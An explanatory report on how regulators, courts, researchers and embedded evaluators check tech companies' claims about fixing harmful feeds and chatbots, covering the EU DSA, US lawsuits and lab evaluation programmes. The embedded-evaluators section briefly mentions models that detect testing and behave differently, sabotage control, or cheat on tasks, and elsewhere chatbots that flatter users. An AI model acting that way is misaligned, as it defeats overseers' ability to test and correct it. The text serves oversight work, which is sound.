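Much of the evidence that companies have repaired their chatbots comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's figures on emotional dependence look much better than Common Sense Media's, but the two used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much ChatGPT has improved. Outsiders need evidence that companies don't control, and sometimes the power to make companies act on it.

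### Why a company's own report is weak evidence

A company that reports on how well it fixed its own product chooses what to measure, holds the data and decides whether to publish, so it can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is accurate.

Suppose a company tries a change that has no effect at all and checks it against 20 unrelated measures, such as complaints, return visits and answers to survey questions. If each measure has a 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one improves is:

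1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A company that tests a product change on 20 measures and finds an improvement on one can announce that improvement and leave out the other 19 results. If it named a single measure before the test and used the usual 5% significance threshold, a change with no real effect would have a 5% chance of appearing to succeed. A company could publicly commit to a measure in advance without giving anyone access to its data.

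Company reports still have some value. An embarrassing admission, such as OpenAI's statement that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, is more credible than a claim of success. Companies can also face penalties for deceiving the public. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge found Facebook had kept making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

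State law allowed up to $5,000 for each of 43,899,725 violations, or about $219.5 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion, which is about five months of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta's lawyer argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The attorney general expects an appeal, which could take three or four years.

If the judgment stands, it could help with harms, including misinformation, that are spread too thinly for any one person to sue over. But it penalizes Meta for what it told the public about misinformation, not for the misinformation itself. A company could avoid a similar penalty by keeping its promises, or by making fewer of them and publishing less about its fixes.

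### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders have several ways to check a company's claims.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | What volunteers see, and how they respond when researchers alter it | Most use on phones, and the company's internal tests |
| Artificial accounts | How a feed or chatbot treats a chosen kind of user | What the product does to real people |
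| Legal right to data | Patterns across many users over long periods | Anything the company never recorded |
| Audit | Whether the company did what its rules and the law require | Harms that neither the rules nor the law mention |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal tests, objections and decisions before a launch | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Feeds are easier than chatbots to study without the company's permission. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm by paying people to switch a setting, and other teams re-ranked posts in volunteers' browsers. Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT with a different reward signal, but they can send it thousands of messages from invented users. This works well for studying flattery, which is visible in the replies. To study emotional dependence, they would have to follow real people for months, ideally with the company randomly assigning some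 of them to a changed version of the chatbot.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines several of these methods. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Such a company must:

1. assess the "systemic risks" of its service and algorithms, including risks to children, elections and users' physical and mental well-being;
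2. take measures to reduce those risks;
3. pay for an independent audit at least once a year;
4. let researchers study the risks. Researchers whom regulators have vetted can request internal data, and others can use whatever is publicly accessible.

The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The table lists some of its main steps against TikTok and Meta in 2026.

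| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| July | TikTok | Protections on children's accounts | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November | TikTok | Recommendations that lead users into "rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding |
| 30 November | Meta | Difficulty of reporting illegal posts | Meta promised changes and avoided a fine |
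| 3 December | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false". The one completed repair in the table was the simplest. The EU's technology chief said in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) that people no longer need up to 20 clicks to report an illegal post. Anyone can check that by counting clicks, but checking a promise to make a feed less harmful takes far more testing.

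The weakest part of the system is its first step, the risk assessment, because it is another report a company writes about itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified this risk, yet the risk remained "largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual assessments.

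### Testing TikTok's repairs

The November case against TikTok is the closest any regulator has come to checking a company's remedy for a narrowing feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials believe it is the first enforcement action anywhere against a large platform's engagement-based recommendations. A rabbit hole is a filter bubble based on subject matter instead of politics. Someone who lingers on a few videos about sadness may get hundreds more.

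The investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because they wanted to test the effect of repetition. They also tested three of TikTok's remedies:

- Its software mixes other subjects into the feed, which they found ineffective.
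- Users can refresh the feed, which helped only briefly.
- Users can tap "not interested", which stopped working after a while.

TikTok's own risk assessments had mentioned some of the problems, but the Commission thinks the company neither analysed them properly nor introduced adequate safeguards.

One official said the team had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. That is encouraging for other outsiders, although few of them can demand internal documents. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design their feeds to pass, but this also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok has not yet given its side.

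The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see instead of signals such as how long they watch. Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter suggests that this would make a feed calmer, but that people might also ask to see less from their political opponents.

Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had used about 10% of its users as a control group that did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok needed a control group to measure whether the changes worked, and they might not have saved him. But in medical research, an outside committee would normally approve a trial like this and could stop it early, while product teams usually run A/B tests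 without one.

### Does European law cover chatbots?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest rules (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so nobody can yet judge the results.

ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that most conversations may not involve a web search, and that it is unclear whether the Act's strictest duties extend to them. The Commission has separated functions before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. However, a company must also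 assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one.

A narrow reading would cover which news sites ChatGPT cites but leave out much of its flattery and most of the conversations in which people become dependent on it. Even under a broad reading, the right to publicly accessible data would reveal little about conversations, because they are private. Vetted researchers could ask for more, but OpenAI would have to protect users who had confided in the chatbot, perhaps by letting researchers analyse the records on its own secure computers.

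The Act already applies to some AI answers in ordinary search engines. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

The EU's AI Act applies to the underlying model, whether or not a product searches the web. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and test them directly, which the DSA's rules on services may not allow. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the strictest duties concern systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice names four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to everyday harm, but the code mainly covers persuasion aimed at large populations or powerful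 decision-makers, so a chatbot that gradually replaces one person's friends doesn't fit well.

### American verdicts and settlements

American courts have put more money at stake than European regulators have, mostly in cases about harm to children. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles reached verdicts on consecutive days in March 2026.

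| Case | Claim | Result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one young woman against Meta and YouTube | They designed their services to be addictive, which harmed her mental health | $6 million | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | It misrepresented how safe Instagram and Facebook were and exposed children to sexual exploitation and mental harm | $375 million in March, then $567 million and ordered changes in August | Meta said it would appeal |
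| 52 attorneys general and Meta | It made its apps addictive to children and hid the risks | Settlement in August of up to $17.1 billion, with changes for teenagers | Meta admitted no wrongdoing |

In June, a Los Angeles judge refused Meta and Google's request to throw out the jury's decision, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July and YouTube did the same within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

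The $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, but the verdict showed other families that a jury might accept the claim. In New Mexico, the changes the judge ordered may matter more than the money, since $942 million is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. The judge told Meta to reduce addictive features, improve its age checks, limit how its chatbots interact with children and cap the hours people under 17 spend on its platforms. The state can review some of the changes, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta replied that it works hard to keep people safe and has been open about the difficulty of finding harmful content.

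Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement also limits teenagers' daily use and late-night access. According to Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, Meta would pay over ten years, which comes to about 3% of its 2025 profit each year. The two sides settled less than ten days into a trial they had expected to last through October. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said Meta settled because of "devastating evidence" emerging in court. A trial can force a company to make internal documents public, and a settlement brings changes sooner but stops more of that evidence from coming out in court.

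None of these cases establishes that feeds create political filter bubbles. A jury also decides whether a company is liable on the evidence in one case, not how much harm its product does to users in general.

### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Chatbot cases began later. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which runs an app of role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so her case never reached a jury.

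The Raine family and others have sued OpenAI over deaths. Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged, has also sued. His case bears more directly on flattery because it concerns whether a company is liable when its chatbot misleads a user who survives. Chatbot makers may find it harder than social media companies to use the American law that protects websites from liability for what users post, because their own models write the answers.

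### Design and lawful speech

Some defenders of online speech think these cases will hurt the people they are meant to protect. Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) argues that the age checks the settlement builds into Meta's services harm all users, especially teenagers. To treat 15-year-olds differently, a company has to estimate or check everyone's age, including adults', which makes it harder to read or post anonymously. A company afraid of lawsuits may also hide lawful posts about depression from teenagers looking for help.

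Liability is a greater threat to small services than to large ones. Meta can pay for age-checking software and years of appeals, but a volunteer-run forum could close after one lawsuit, or remove every discussion that might lead to one. Heavy liability could therefore leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

Supporters of the lawsuits reply that the suits target design, not content. The Los Angeles verdict concerned features that made the services addictive, and Commission officials stressed that they did not want TikTok to remove videos. The DSA also partly addresses the worry about small services by reserving its strictest duties for very large ones.

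This reply works well for a daily time limit or infinite scroll, which a company can change without considering what any post is about. It is less convincing for ranking. TikTok's feed can't show fewer videos about sadness in a row unless software identifies those videos and someone decides how many are too many. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to give users controls that work, such as a "not interested" button with a lasting effect. Each user would then decide which lawful posts to see less of.

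### Evaluators inside the labs

Frontier labs have begun to let outsiders work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some dangers arise while a company is still using the model internally, and others depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

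| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with access much like an employee's | Mainly severe risks |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six-week pilot | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

Anthropic announced METR's access in October 2026, and can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced its own programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme includes METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme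 falls far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he praises its choice of partners and points out that nobody forced it to let them in.

These projects are mostly about severe risks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on whether models sabotage attempts to control them, and none of its four areas concerns lonely users or one-sided answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more relevant work, which is checking whether the company's tests measure the behaviour they are supposed to. Transluce could also check whether a test for sycophancy misses flattery that builds up over a month.

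An evaluator of everyday harms would need different access: the results of A/B tests, records of long-term use and the reasons for each launch. With this access, an evaluator could have seen that OpenAI's testers objected to the flattering GPT-4o update before its launch. The evaluator could not have stopped the launch, but executives would have known that he or she might publish the objection. Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. The same right would be just as useful to an evaluator of everyday harms, since readers could see which records a company had withheld.

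The White House accord of September 2026 may bring in more outsiders. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to check. The commitments are voluntary, and audits will cover flattery or dependence only if the standards or the auditors' contracts include them.

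### Who can make the change

Outside pressure can't replace competent safety staff. A regulator can fine TikTok, but only its engineers can rebuild the feed. OpenAI's staff have to choose the reward signals that make ChatGPT less flattering, and they know better than a judge which changes are likely to cause new problems. If a court orders a company to cap children's hours, employees still have to write the software and decide how to deal with a child who opens a second account.

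Outside pressure can give safety teams more influence. Facebook's employees had warned that the company couldn't keep its promises, TikTok's assessments had mentioned some of the problems with its feed, and Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements. In each case, people inside the company knew about at least part of the problem, but the company failed to act adequately, according to the judge or the Commission. Someone on a safety team who can point to a possible fine of 6% of turnover has a better chance of winning an argument for a change that would slightly reduce engagement.

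The same pressure can make companies wary of studying the harms their products may cause. An internal warning may later become evidence in court, so lawyers may advise managers not to commission the study that would produce it. A company that never studies whether its chatbot makes people lonelier, for example, will have fewer damaging documents to hand over. The DSA counters this by requiring the largest services to assess their risks every year, while American lawsuits impose no general duty to investigate.
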